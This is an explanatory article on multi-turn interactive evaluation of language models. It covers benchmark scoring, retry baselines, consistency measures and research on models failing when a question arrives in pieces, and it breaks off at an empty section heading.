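# Multi-turn interactive evaluation of language models: what feedback, clarifying questions and hints show that a single answer does not

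## From one question and one answer to a conversation

Multi-turn interactive evaluation tests language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by holding a conversation with them and scoring the result. Most tests of these models have only one turn, which is a message to the model and its reply. A researcher sends one complete question, the model answers, and a program compares the answer with an answer key. An interactive test has several turns, in which the model may receive new facts or ask for something, or a person may object to an answer or help with it.

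### How a standard benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that different research groups use to test their models under the same rules. A model's single-turn score is the share of questions it answers correctly in one reply when given each question in full. This section introduces three benchmarks because designers of interactive tests have reused their questions.

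GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues hired people to write them and set aside about 1,000 for testing (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reprints one of the training problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72. Only the final answer is scored, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning, or reason well and fail because of a slip in the last addition.

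The problems in MATH are harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 of them from high school competitions. One asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one pair, and two different colors make six more, so the answer is 7. The model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the key, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. A three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, working by hand for an hour, got 18 out of 20.

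MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from law and medicine to elementary mathematics, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions. One economics question is about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply increases (the correct answer), decreases or stays the same, or that the discount rate changes. The model only has to produce the right letter, and guessing would give 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time scored 43.9%, and estimates that experts in each subject would reach 89.8%.

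Current models have largely saturated all three. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the highest level so far and their scores are too close together to distinguish statistically. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the top five models on their list scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. They estimate the standard error of that one-point gap at 3.4 points, which is large because their formula deliberately counts 500 problems as if they were about 22. The usual formula gives roughly 0.7 points, but even then the gap is not significant at the customary 95% level.

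*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU and that newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, have no published MMLU score. GSM8K saturated earlier. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers had come to blame the remaining errors on mistakes in the answer key and were moving on to harder tests. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives GSM8K 0.0865 for resistance to saturation, compared with 0.6102 for FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

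A score near the maximum reflects little of what a model wrote. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to use more of it. The researchers kept only correct solutions, had a language model compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than for a baseline that had only the saturated scores and so could do no better than assign every new model the average ability of older ones. The method was less reliable in mathematics, and it did not beat the baseline in three of the half-year periods they tested. The models also worked through their tasks without a user, so the results are not direct evidence about conversation. They do show that information is lost when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Interactive tests try to recover some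 of it by adding feedback, clarifying questions or hints.

### The parts of a multi-turn test

A conversation needs a the tested model can talk to and rules for when it ends. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes one such setup in detail. The tested model, called the assistant, receives only the background it needs, such as the layout of a database. It is not told that the question is incomplete or that more messages will follow, because an ordinary user would not announce this either.

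The user can be a person or a simulated user, which is a program, usually another language model, that plays the person. In Laban and Hayashi's test, a cheap model holds all the facts of the problem and decides which one to reveal next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called MINT with two kinds of user. One responds to a failed attempt only with "Your answer is wrong". The other is GPT-4, which writes suggestions as a patient teacher would. Simulation is useful mainly because it saves money and is repeatable. People needed on average 96 seconds to write one such comment, which comes to about $90 per hundred comments at US wages. Running a model through MINT with GPT-4's comments cost around $100, roughly 7% of what human annotators would have cost. How closely a simulated user behaves like a person is a separate and difficult question.

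The test then needs a way to decide whether the model has succeeded. For mathematics and code, this can be a verifier, a procedure that checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code. (Cobbe and colleagues use the word differently, for a second model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct.) Open-ended replies have no answer key, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades answers or classifies replies. Many tests use both. Laban and Hayashi have a judge model sort every reply into one of seven kinds, including a request for clarification, a refusal and an attempt at an answer. Only for attempts, another step extracts the answer from the surrounding explanation, and a task-specific check scores it. They read several hundred conversations and found mistakes by the simulated user or in the sorting and extraction steps in fewer than 5%, and mistakes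 that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

Judge models are less reliable when they must work out the correct answer themselves. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 comparisons, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. When it was given a reference solution, the number fell to 3. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is now an old model, but giving the judge the known answer takes little effort and there is no good reason to leave it out.

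The last parts are the stopping rule and the turn limit. Laban and Hayashi end the conversation when the model answers correctly or the user has no facts left to reveal. MINT stops after a correct solution, after two proposed solutions, or at a turn limit, which is at most five. In MINT the model can also spend a turn running a Python program and reading the output, so five turns do not mean five user messages. These rules affect the score because a test that stops at the first correct answer gives credit for a lucky second try, and one with a tight limit penalizes a model that asks before it answers.

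What remains at the end is the interaction trace, the full record of the conversation with any ratings attached to it.

### One problem, four conversations

The problem about Natalia's clips shows how much the form of the conversation matters. If the user gives the whole problem at once, the conversation takes one turn and the answer is 72.

Suppose instead that the user gives the facts over several messages. The user first asks only how many clips Natalia sold in April and May together, then adds that she sold 48 in April, and then that she sold half as many in May. The model can't work out the total until the third message, and if it has already assumed equal sales in both months and answered 96, it has to drop that guess. This tests whether the model can combine information from several messages and abandon an early assumption.

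The user can also leave out a fact the model needs and supply it only if the model asks. For example, the message might give the 48 clips sold in April and ask for the total over April and May, without giving a figure for May. A good reply is a clarifying question, which asks for information missing from the request, such as "How many did she sell in May?" This tests whether the model notices that something is missing and knows what it is.

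In the third conversation, the model has the complete problem from the start and gets it wrong. Suppose it reads "half as many" backwards, takes May's sales to be 96 and answers 144. The user replies that this is wrong. This is the simplest form of feedback, which is a message about an attempt already made. It tests whether a model can find its own mistake after being told there is one. The same reply sent after a correct answer of 72 would test whether the model keeps a right answer when someone doubts it without cause.

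A hint gives the model more information. After the model answers 144, the user says that Natalia sold fewer clips in May than in April. This points to the faulty step without stating 24 or 72, and it tests whether the model can use partial help. A researcher who prepares several hints, from vague to specific, can also record how much help the model needed.

### Separate subtasks, or one task over several turns

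All four conversations end in the same numerical answer, so the same verifier can score them, and each result can be compared with the single-turn score for the same problem. Many multi-turn tests do not allow this comparison.

The best-known early example is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They built it because scores on benchmarks like MMLU barely distinguished a raw model from one trained to be a good assistant, although users strongly preferred the second. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one writing question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. People or a judge model then rate the replies.

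One mathematics item gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The follow-up asks for x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, the first answer also gives the only real solution to the second question. But a model that knew the function could solve the second question without seeing the first, and a grader could mark either reply alone. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic, meaning that the turns are related but the conversation can be split into subtasks that a grader can evaluate in isolation.

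If a model does worse on the follow-ups in MT-Bench, the conversation may have hurt its performance, or the follow-ups may simply be harder questions. There is no single-turn score on the same items to compare with. Laban and Hayashi get that comparison by starting from existing single-turn questions. In one, from GSM8K, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. They gave models the problem whole, and also cut into five pieces that a simulated user reveals over the conversation. Both versions contain the same facts and have the same answer, so if a model solves the first and fails the second, the arithmetic can't explain the failure. Every model they tried did worse with the pieces, which means that a question models already answer well in a single turn can still be informative.

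They go further and call it artificial to treat multi-turn ability as needing separate tasks. That seems too strong, because people ask follow-up questions and want texts rewritten under new constraints, and MT-Bench tests whether a model can carry out such requests with the earlier turns in its context. But MT-Bench cannot show what a model loses or gains by working on one task over several turns.

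A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn scores requires the same questions, and reusing an existing benchmark does not guarantee this. MINT takes items from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, among other sources, but Wang and colleagues removed those that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns and then sampled from the rest. This left 48 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The filtering made these 48 harder than average, so a model's score on them should not be compared with its published score on the full set.

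### How common such conversations are

Wang and colleagues found that roughly 73% of about 94,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users, had more than one turn. Laban and Hayashi cite earlier studies of chat logs, which found that users often leave out part of what the model needs to know. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that most widely used benchmarks still test systems without any human involvement, although people supervise and steer them in many real deployments.

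The 73% figure should be read with caution because it dates from 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. People also probably share conversations they find interesting, which may well favor longer ones. The figure counts any second message, even a thank-you or a change of subject, so the share of conversations in which several turns serve one task must be lower.

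## How a conversation is scored, and why more tries look like learning

Researchers can score a test with one reply per question by the share of correct answers alone. When a model can try again, they also want to know how much it improves during the conversation and whether running the conversation again would give the same result. But the most common measures of improvement go up even if the model learns nothing from what the user tells it.

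### Accuracy after several attempts

The basic score is acc@K, the share of problems a model solves within K attempts. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems on its first attempt and another 20 on its second, acc@1 is 30% and acc@2 is 50%. The score can't fall as K grows, because a problem counts as solved from the first correct attempt onward.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measure improvement in two ways in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* Raw gain is acc@K minus acc@1. Normalized gain divides this by 1 minus acc@1, which gives the share of initially unsolved problems that the model solves by the end. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a raw gain of 40 points, and one that goes from 80% to 90% has a raw gain of 10. Both have a normalized gain of 0.5, because each solved half of the problems it first missed. Normalized gain avoids penalizing strong models for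 having little room to improve, but it becomes erratic when initial accuracy is close to 100%. If a model starts with 98 of 100 problems solved, solving one more raises its normalized gain from 0 to 0.5.

For MINT, Wang and colleagues ran each model with limits of one to five turns and fitted a straight line to the results by least squares. This method chooses a and b to minimize the sum of (a + b·k − SR_k)², where SR_k is the success rate with a limit of k turns. The slope b is the average number of percentage points gained per extra turn. GPT-3.5 solved 2.7%, 16.9%, 24.1%, 31.7% and 36.2% of the problems, a slope of 8.2. Claude Instant had almost the same slope, 8.0, but gained 20 points from the second turn and only 1.5 from the fifth. Because gains can be this uneven, Wang and colleagues call the slope a rough estimate. They also started from scratch at each limit, so their success rate,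 unlike acc@K, can fall as the limit rises. One small Code Llama model solved 7.2% of the problems with four turns and 4.3% with five.

### Improvement without any feedback

Suppose two models make independent attempts at each problem. The uniform model has a 0.3 chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it solves 83% of the problems within five attempts. The patchy model has a 0.6 chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. It also solves 30% on the first attempt, but only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%, within five, which is nearly every problem it can solve.

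| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Patchy model | 30% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 49% |

Neither model used any feedback. But if a researcher had sent criticism after every failed attempt and seen these numbers, they could have reported normalized gains of 0.76 and 0.28, or slopes of 13 and 4.6 points per attempt. They might well have concluded that the uniform model is much better at learning from criticism.

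As the example shows, the single-turn score isn't enough to calculate the effect of retries and subtract it. The expected score after K independent attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's chance of solving each problem, so it depends on how those chances are spread across problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the curve for Beta distributions, a flexible family of such spreads. The Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7 also averages 0.3, but it puts most problems close to 0 or 1 and gives an expected score of 53% after five attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) attributes the shortfall to correlation. If failure on one attempt makes failure on the next more likely, extra attempts add less than the average score suggests.

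*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as the number of attempts grows, the score approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. That share is 100% for the uniform model and 50% for the patchy one. So if the patchy model reached 60% in a conversation with a teacher, something other than luck must have helped, because retries alone would not have raised its score above 50%.

### What the stopping rule gives away

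The 83% also depends on a verifier that has the answer key. After five fresh attempts, the uniform model may have produced five different answers, and a user without the key would have to choose among them.

Most interactive tests stop at the first correct answer, so a model can also infer from the conversation continuing that its last answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses and never repeats a rejected option succeeds 25% of the time within one attempt, 50% within two and 100% within four. Wang and colleagues removed questions with fewer than four options from MINT because random guessing does well on them. But MINT allows two proposed solutions, so a guesser could still get half of the four-option questions right.

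*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps models to be told whether each answer is correct when they can submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition, models received this feedback, and in the other they saw only "Your answer has been saved". On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25 points with the feedback and 9 without it. The study left out the multiple-choice questions, so eliminating options can't explain the difference. On three of the five benchmarks compared, however, the feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

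Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct solution kept it. I expect a user to read the last answer, so scoring the last submission is usually more realistic.

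Stopping at the first correct answer can also make a result more convincing. In the test by Laban and Hayashi, and in *ERGO* (2025), a later study that uses their setup, a model that receives a question in pieces may get several chances to answer, while the same model gets only one when it sees the whole question. The extra chances favor the conversation, so they can't be why models did worse in it.

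### Comparing with retries, and at equal cost

To measure what feedback adds, researchers need a repeated-attempt baseline, the score the same model reaches with the same number of tries but no informative feedback. If the patchy model reached 65% with feedback, its raw gain would be 35 points, but only 16 of those would exceed what it achieves by retrying alone.

There are two ways to build this baseline. Cupiał and colleagues keep the model's earlier attempts in the conversation but leave out the teacher's comments. The alternative is to start afresh each time, so the model never sees its failures. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) used both with small coding models. Its placebo condition showed the model its failed program but nothing informative about it. The difference between real feedback and the placebo measures the effect of the feedback's content. The difference between the placebo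 and a fresh start measures the effect of seeing the failed program, which was harmful for the two smallest models. Both baselines are needed to separate these effects.

Fresh starts are a convenient baseline because ordinary single-turn runs are enough to estimate it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines the estimate as the probability that K runs, chosen at random from those recorded, include at least one success. If 3 of 10 runs on a problem were correct, 231 of the 252 possible groups of five contain a correct run, which gives 0.92. Using the observed success rate of 0.3 directly gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, but this method produces estimates that are too low on average.

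Gains from retries and gains from feedback may be largely unrelated. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts that had feedback between them. Across 26 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the final scores in the two setups had a correlation of 0.68, partly because both scores include the same first attempt. The correlation between improvements after the first attempt was −0.08. With 26 pairs, the true correlation could still be moderately positive or negative, but the result gives no support to the idea that models that gain a lot from retries also gain a lot from feedback.

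Even with the same number of attempts, a conversation uses more tokens (words or fragments of words) than separate fresh attempts, because the model rereads everything so far before each reply. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, each attempt 1,000 and each feedback message 200. Five fresh attempts then use 6,000 tokens, and five attempts in one conversation use 18,000. With 18,000 tokens, the uniform model could make 15 fresh attempts and would solve 99.5% of the problems. The difference in price is smaller, since providers usually charge less for reading than for writing. Yen and colleagues instead compare success rates by dollars per task.

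A single-turn baseline also needs an adequate token budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on 12 FrontierMath problems, and models that were never told whether their answers were correct gained 11 points on average. The researchers recommend comparing models at matched token budgets and reporting performance over a range of budgets. Comparisons between a conversation and a single reply should also use matched budgets, because otherwise some of the benefit attributed to the conversation may come from the extra computation.

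### Average performance and consistency

Running the same conversation again can give a different result, because the model and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran every conversation ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. They report the mean score, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score over the runs of one question, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They average both over all questions.

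They explain the difference with an imaginary model that attempts ten questions ten times each. When the model gets each question whole, it solves nine of them in every run and the tenth in none, so its mean and aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is 0. Suppose its mean falls to 60 when it gets the questions in pieces. If it still solves six questions every time and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in six or seven of the ten runs, its aptitude is still 90, because the best runs succeed, but its unreliability has risen to 90, because the worst runs fail.

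Retries would help only the unreliable model, which would solve almost 90% of the questions within five fresh attempts. The model that has lost aptitude would stay at 60% however often it tried. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, greater unreliability accounted for most of the loss.

A mean can also hide changes that cancel out. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies these measures to models that answer questions using document search. One model's mean barely changed in conversation, but its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse.

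Percentiles are a crude measure when answers are only right or wrong. With ten runs and the usual interpolation, a question the model solves twice and one it solves eight times both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude also depends on the number of runs. One success in ten runs gives an aptitude of 10, one in five gives 60 and one in three gives 80. *ERGO* used three runs and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* used five, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Laban and Hayashi.

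A stricter measure of consistency is the chance that a model gets all K attempts right. For five attempts, this is 0.2% for the uniform model and 3.9% for the patchy one, so the patchy model now looks better, although it looked much worse when one success was enough.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gap in current models between answering correctly at least once and answering correctly every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and are grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they reached 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and versions, they averaged 85.8%. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from questions about images, so the gap is probably smaller for text alone.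 All the questions were single-turn, so models are somewhat inconsistent even before a conversation adds its own variation.

Repeated runs are expensive, and many tests run each conversation only once. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, ran two GPT-6 models three times to check how much this matters. The standard deviation of a model's overall pass rate was at most 2 points. For individual chat tasks, agreement between runs was only moderate, at about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One run per conversation is therefore enough to tell apart two models that differ by more than a few points, but it is a much less reliable guide to which problems a model can solve.

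The choice of conversations also adds uncertainty. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) estimates this uncertainty by randomly resampling whole conversations from the benchmark 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Resampling individual grades instead would treat several grades from one conversation as independent evidence and make the result look more certain than it is. The resulting uncertainty intervals still leave out the randomness in the model's replies. Measuring that randomness takes repeated runs, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses only a few runs to estimate the chance of being right every time. It assumes that success chances follow a mixture of Beta distributions.

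## When the question arrives in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and fill in the details over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) roughly estimates how common this is by counting the distinct content words a user wrote in a conversation. In 30.1% of commercial conversations, and 48.7% of those in the PRISM collection, no single message contained more than half of these words. The measure also picks up changes of subject, so it probably overstates how often people spread one request over several messages.

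The best-known test of how models handle a question that arrives in pieces is by Laban and Hayashi. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and the code is on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page.

### How to cut up a question

A sharded question is a complete question split into pieces, or shards, that the user reveals one per turn. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for the snowball fight. In later turns, the user reveals that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The detail about his sister doesn't affect the answer. A model given everything except the melting rate can reasonably answer three hours, but it must change its answer to five hours when the user reveals that rate.

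Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o pick out the separate facts in each question and dropped questions with fewer than three. GPT-4o then rewrote the facts as short conversational messages. The overall goal always comes first, and the other messages have to make sense in any order. To check that no information was lost, the researchers combined the messages into one, once in order and once with all but the first shuffled. They kept a question only if the average score on both versions was at least 80% of the score on the original wording. Two of the researchers also reviewed every question by hand.

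In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and picks the piece that best fits the conversation. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the user can reply with that fact. But if the model gives a wrong answer, such as three hours, the user gives the next fact without objecting.

The experiment used the full question, the sharded version, and a concatenated version that put all the pieces in one message as a list. The concatenated version shows whether the new wording alone makes a question harder.

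Laban and Hayashi prepared 600 questions in six tasks. Four tasks have right or wrong answers: GSM8K word problems, Python functions, database queries and "actions" (commands to other software, such as playing songs by a given artist). The other two, captioning tables and summarizing about twenty documents, are scored from 0 to 100. Fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, were tested on every question ten times in each condition, except that two models skipped the summaries because they could not fit the documents. The experiment took more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

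### How much models lost

On average, models lost 39% of their score when the question arrived in pieces. In mathematics, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.2% to 64.3%. With all the pieces in one message, they scored 89.7% and 89.3%, so rewording the question to split it explains little of the loss. Across all models and tasks, scores with the pieces in one message were 95.1% of those on the original question. Small models were more sensitive to the rewording.

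Averaged over the fifteen models, the score fell from 87% to 60% in mathematics, one of the smaller drops, and from 88% to 36% on database queries. Scores fell in all but one of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, whose score for table captions rose from 27.7 to 27.9. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, although they work through a problem at length before they reply.

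Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Aptitude, the score in a model's best runs, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs, rose by 112% to about 50 points. So a model often solved a question in one conversation and failed it in another with the same facts.

Splitting a question into two pieces is enough to cause this. Laban and Hayashi took 31 questions that had been split into eight pieces and merged the pieces step by step, making versions with every number of pieces from one to eight. GPT-4o scored 100 in its best runs and 81 in its worst when the whole question came in one message, but 87 and 38 when it came in two pieces. Laban and Hayashi conclude that splitting the question further makes little difference, but GPT-4o's gap between best and worst runs grew from 49 points with two pieces to 71 with eight. They also point out that these questions were more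 complex than most in the test, so even half of one contains a lot of information. Splitting a simple question in two may have a smaller effect.

### Reconciling 39%, 35% and 25 points

The paper also reports falls of 35% and 25 points. The 39% is an average of relative losses. For each model and task, the researchers divided the sharded score by the full score, and these ratios average 61%. Every task counts equally, even those with low scores. GPT-4.1 lost 13 points in summarization and 21 in mathematics, but the summarization loss counts more because it was half of the model's full score on that task.

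The introduction reports the 25-point drop, from an average of 90% on complete questions to 65% on questions in pieces. That is a relative fall of only 28%, so it can't be the same average. A plain average of all scores in the results table falls 27 points, from 67 to 40. The drop in the introduction is therefore about the right size, but 90 and 65 are closer to the averages for mathematics alone.

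The 35% appears only in the opening figure of the 2025 preprint, and the conference version has 39% in the same place. The number may have originally meant percentage points, because the average on the four right-or-wrong tasks fell by 35 points, from 84 to 49. The models lost 39% of their score, or about 27 points.

### Why models fail on questions they can solve

Laban and Hayashi propose four causes, based on patterns in the recorded conversations. One is that models answer too early. In mathematics and code, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. An early wrong guess doesn't lower the score directly, because the model gets credit for its best answer at any turn, so any harm must come from the guess's effect on later answers. But part of the gap could arise because models guess early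 mainly on questions where it is hard to notice that a fact is missing, and those questions may be harder anyway.

Models also rely too much on their earlier wrong answers. When a user asked for a total number of calories, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the question. It kept updating these invented details as the user supplied the real facts, and finally gave the calories for only one of the two items the user had asked about. The same habit shows in the length of final attempts, which were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete question. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when the question arrived in pieces, compared with 668 when the model had the whole question from the start.

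The researchers say long replies make this worse because they leave more room for assumptions. When they sorted the ten runs of each question by reply length, the fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. In mathematics the scores were 62.9 and 56.1. The long replies could also be an effect, since a model that is already confused may write more.

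The remaining cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. The evidence comes from summarization, where the user supplies new documents at every turn and the citations show which ones the model used. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns. This neglect may matter little for a word problem with five short facts.

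A small extra experiment suggests that models struggle mainly when they have to revise earlier work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents into English, receiving two sentences per turn, and did no worse than when they received the whole document at once. Each new piece only adds to a translation, whereas one new fact in the snowball problem can change the whole answer.

### Repeating the facts and reducing randomness

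If models simply lose track of the facts, repeating those facts should help. Laban and Hayashi tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Same, with all earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
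| Same, with one summary of all pieces at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repetition at every turn closed 18% of the gap to the full score for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The summary at the end helped more, but a real system would not know which message is the last. The summary told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every fact in the concatenated question, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with that question. The main difference was the earlier conversation, so something in it must have lowered the score.

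The researchers also lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. With complete questions, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the questions came in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when both the model and the simulated user were set to zero. Small numerical differences in the hardware still change a word occasionally, and one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it. Warning the model in advance that the conversation would probably be long and incomplete raised scores by only 1%.

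### Misread users or misleading replies

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models fail because they misjudge what the user means. They consider early guesses reasonable, since developers train models to be helpful and often penalize evasive replies. The model fills in missing details with what an average user would want, and the simulated user never corrects it.

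They split performance into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a reply, and I is a possible intention of the user. The sum runs over all possible intentions. P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers intention I from the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives reply R after inferring I. Suppose a model understands the snowball problem in 70% of conversations, solves it 95% of the time when it understands it, and always answers wrongly when it doesn't. It then succeeds in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of conversations, and perfect arithmetic would raise this only to 70%.

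Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. As evidence, they say that the relative loss in Laban and Hayashi's data is "remarkably constant" at about 60% for all models. But 60% is the share of performance that models kept. The last column of the original table is the sharded score divided by the full score, and it averages 61%. The average loss was therefore about 39%, and it varied from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2.

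The claim about missing information does not fit the test well, because the user has revealed every fact by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same facts in one message. Missing information can explain a bad guess at the second turn but not a wrong answer at the end. Also, in the formula, the conversation affects the reply only through the intention the model infers, which leaves out the possibility that a model understands the question and still copies a mistake from its earlier work.

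Even so, their proposed remedy works well. A second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a few written rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with the complete versions of the same questions. To derive these rules, Liu and colleagues used five questions per task, which they left out of the test. They ran each remaining question five times and presented the pieces in a logical order.

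| GPT-5.2 | Code | Database | Actions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 83.2 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| In pieces | 39.4 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| In pieces, with mediator | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 72.6 |

The paper gives 92.7 as the average for full questions, but its four scores average 91.1, so the mediator recovered about 57% of the loss overall and 44% in mathematics. Tools that only help a model remember recovered much less. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6 to 54.7 with a plain summary of the conversation, to 56.5 with a memory system that stores facts about the user, and to 73.9 with the mediator.

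Liu and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the mediator also hides the assistant's earlier replies, since one of its rules was to collect facts only from the user's messages. The gain would therefore also be expected if models are misled by their own earlier wrong answers.

A more direct test is to delete the model's replies and keep the user's messages unchanged. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) does this with sharded mathematics problems and describes cases in which the model recovered. In some, a detail the model had invented early on had spread through the later turns. In another, faulty reasoning carried over between turns had led the model to declare the problem impossible.

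*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a stronger experiment. The researchers replayed fixed conversations on questions selected for difficulty and had GPT-5-mini write only the final reply. It solved 15.8% of the coding questions when given the whole conversation, and 64.4% when another copy of the model first rebuilt the request from the user's messages. But when that copy could also read the assistant's replies, accuracy in mathematics and code fell below the level without its help. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap.

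These results favor Laban and Hayashi's explanation for failures at the end of a conversation, although Liu and colleagues may well be right about why models guess in the first place. They also bear on Laban and Hayashi's advice that users ask a confused model to consolidate everything they have said, then paste the result into a new conversation. Since the model's summary may repeat its own errors, users are probably safer copying their own messages.

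Deleting the model's replies works only if the user's messages contain everything the model needs. If a user asks for a change to the second sentence of a draft, the model has to see the draft. In a customer service test where models operate software tools, the results of their actions appear only on the assistant's side of the conversation, and deleting that side reduced every model's success rate to 0%.

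### Whether newer models do better

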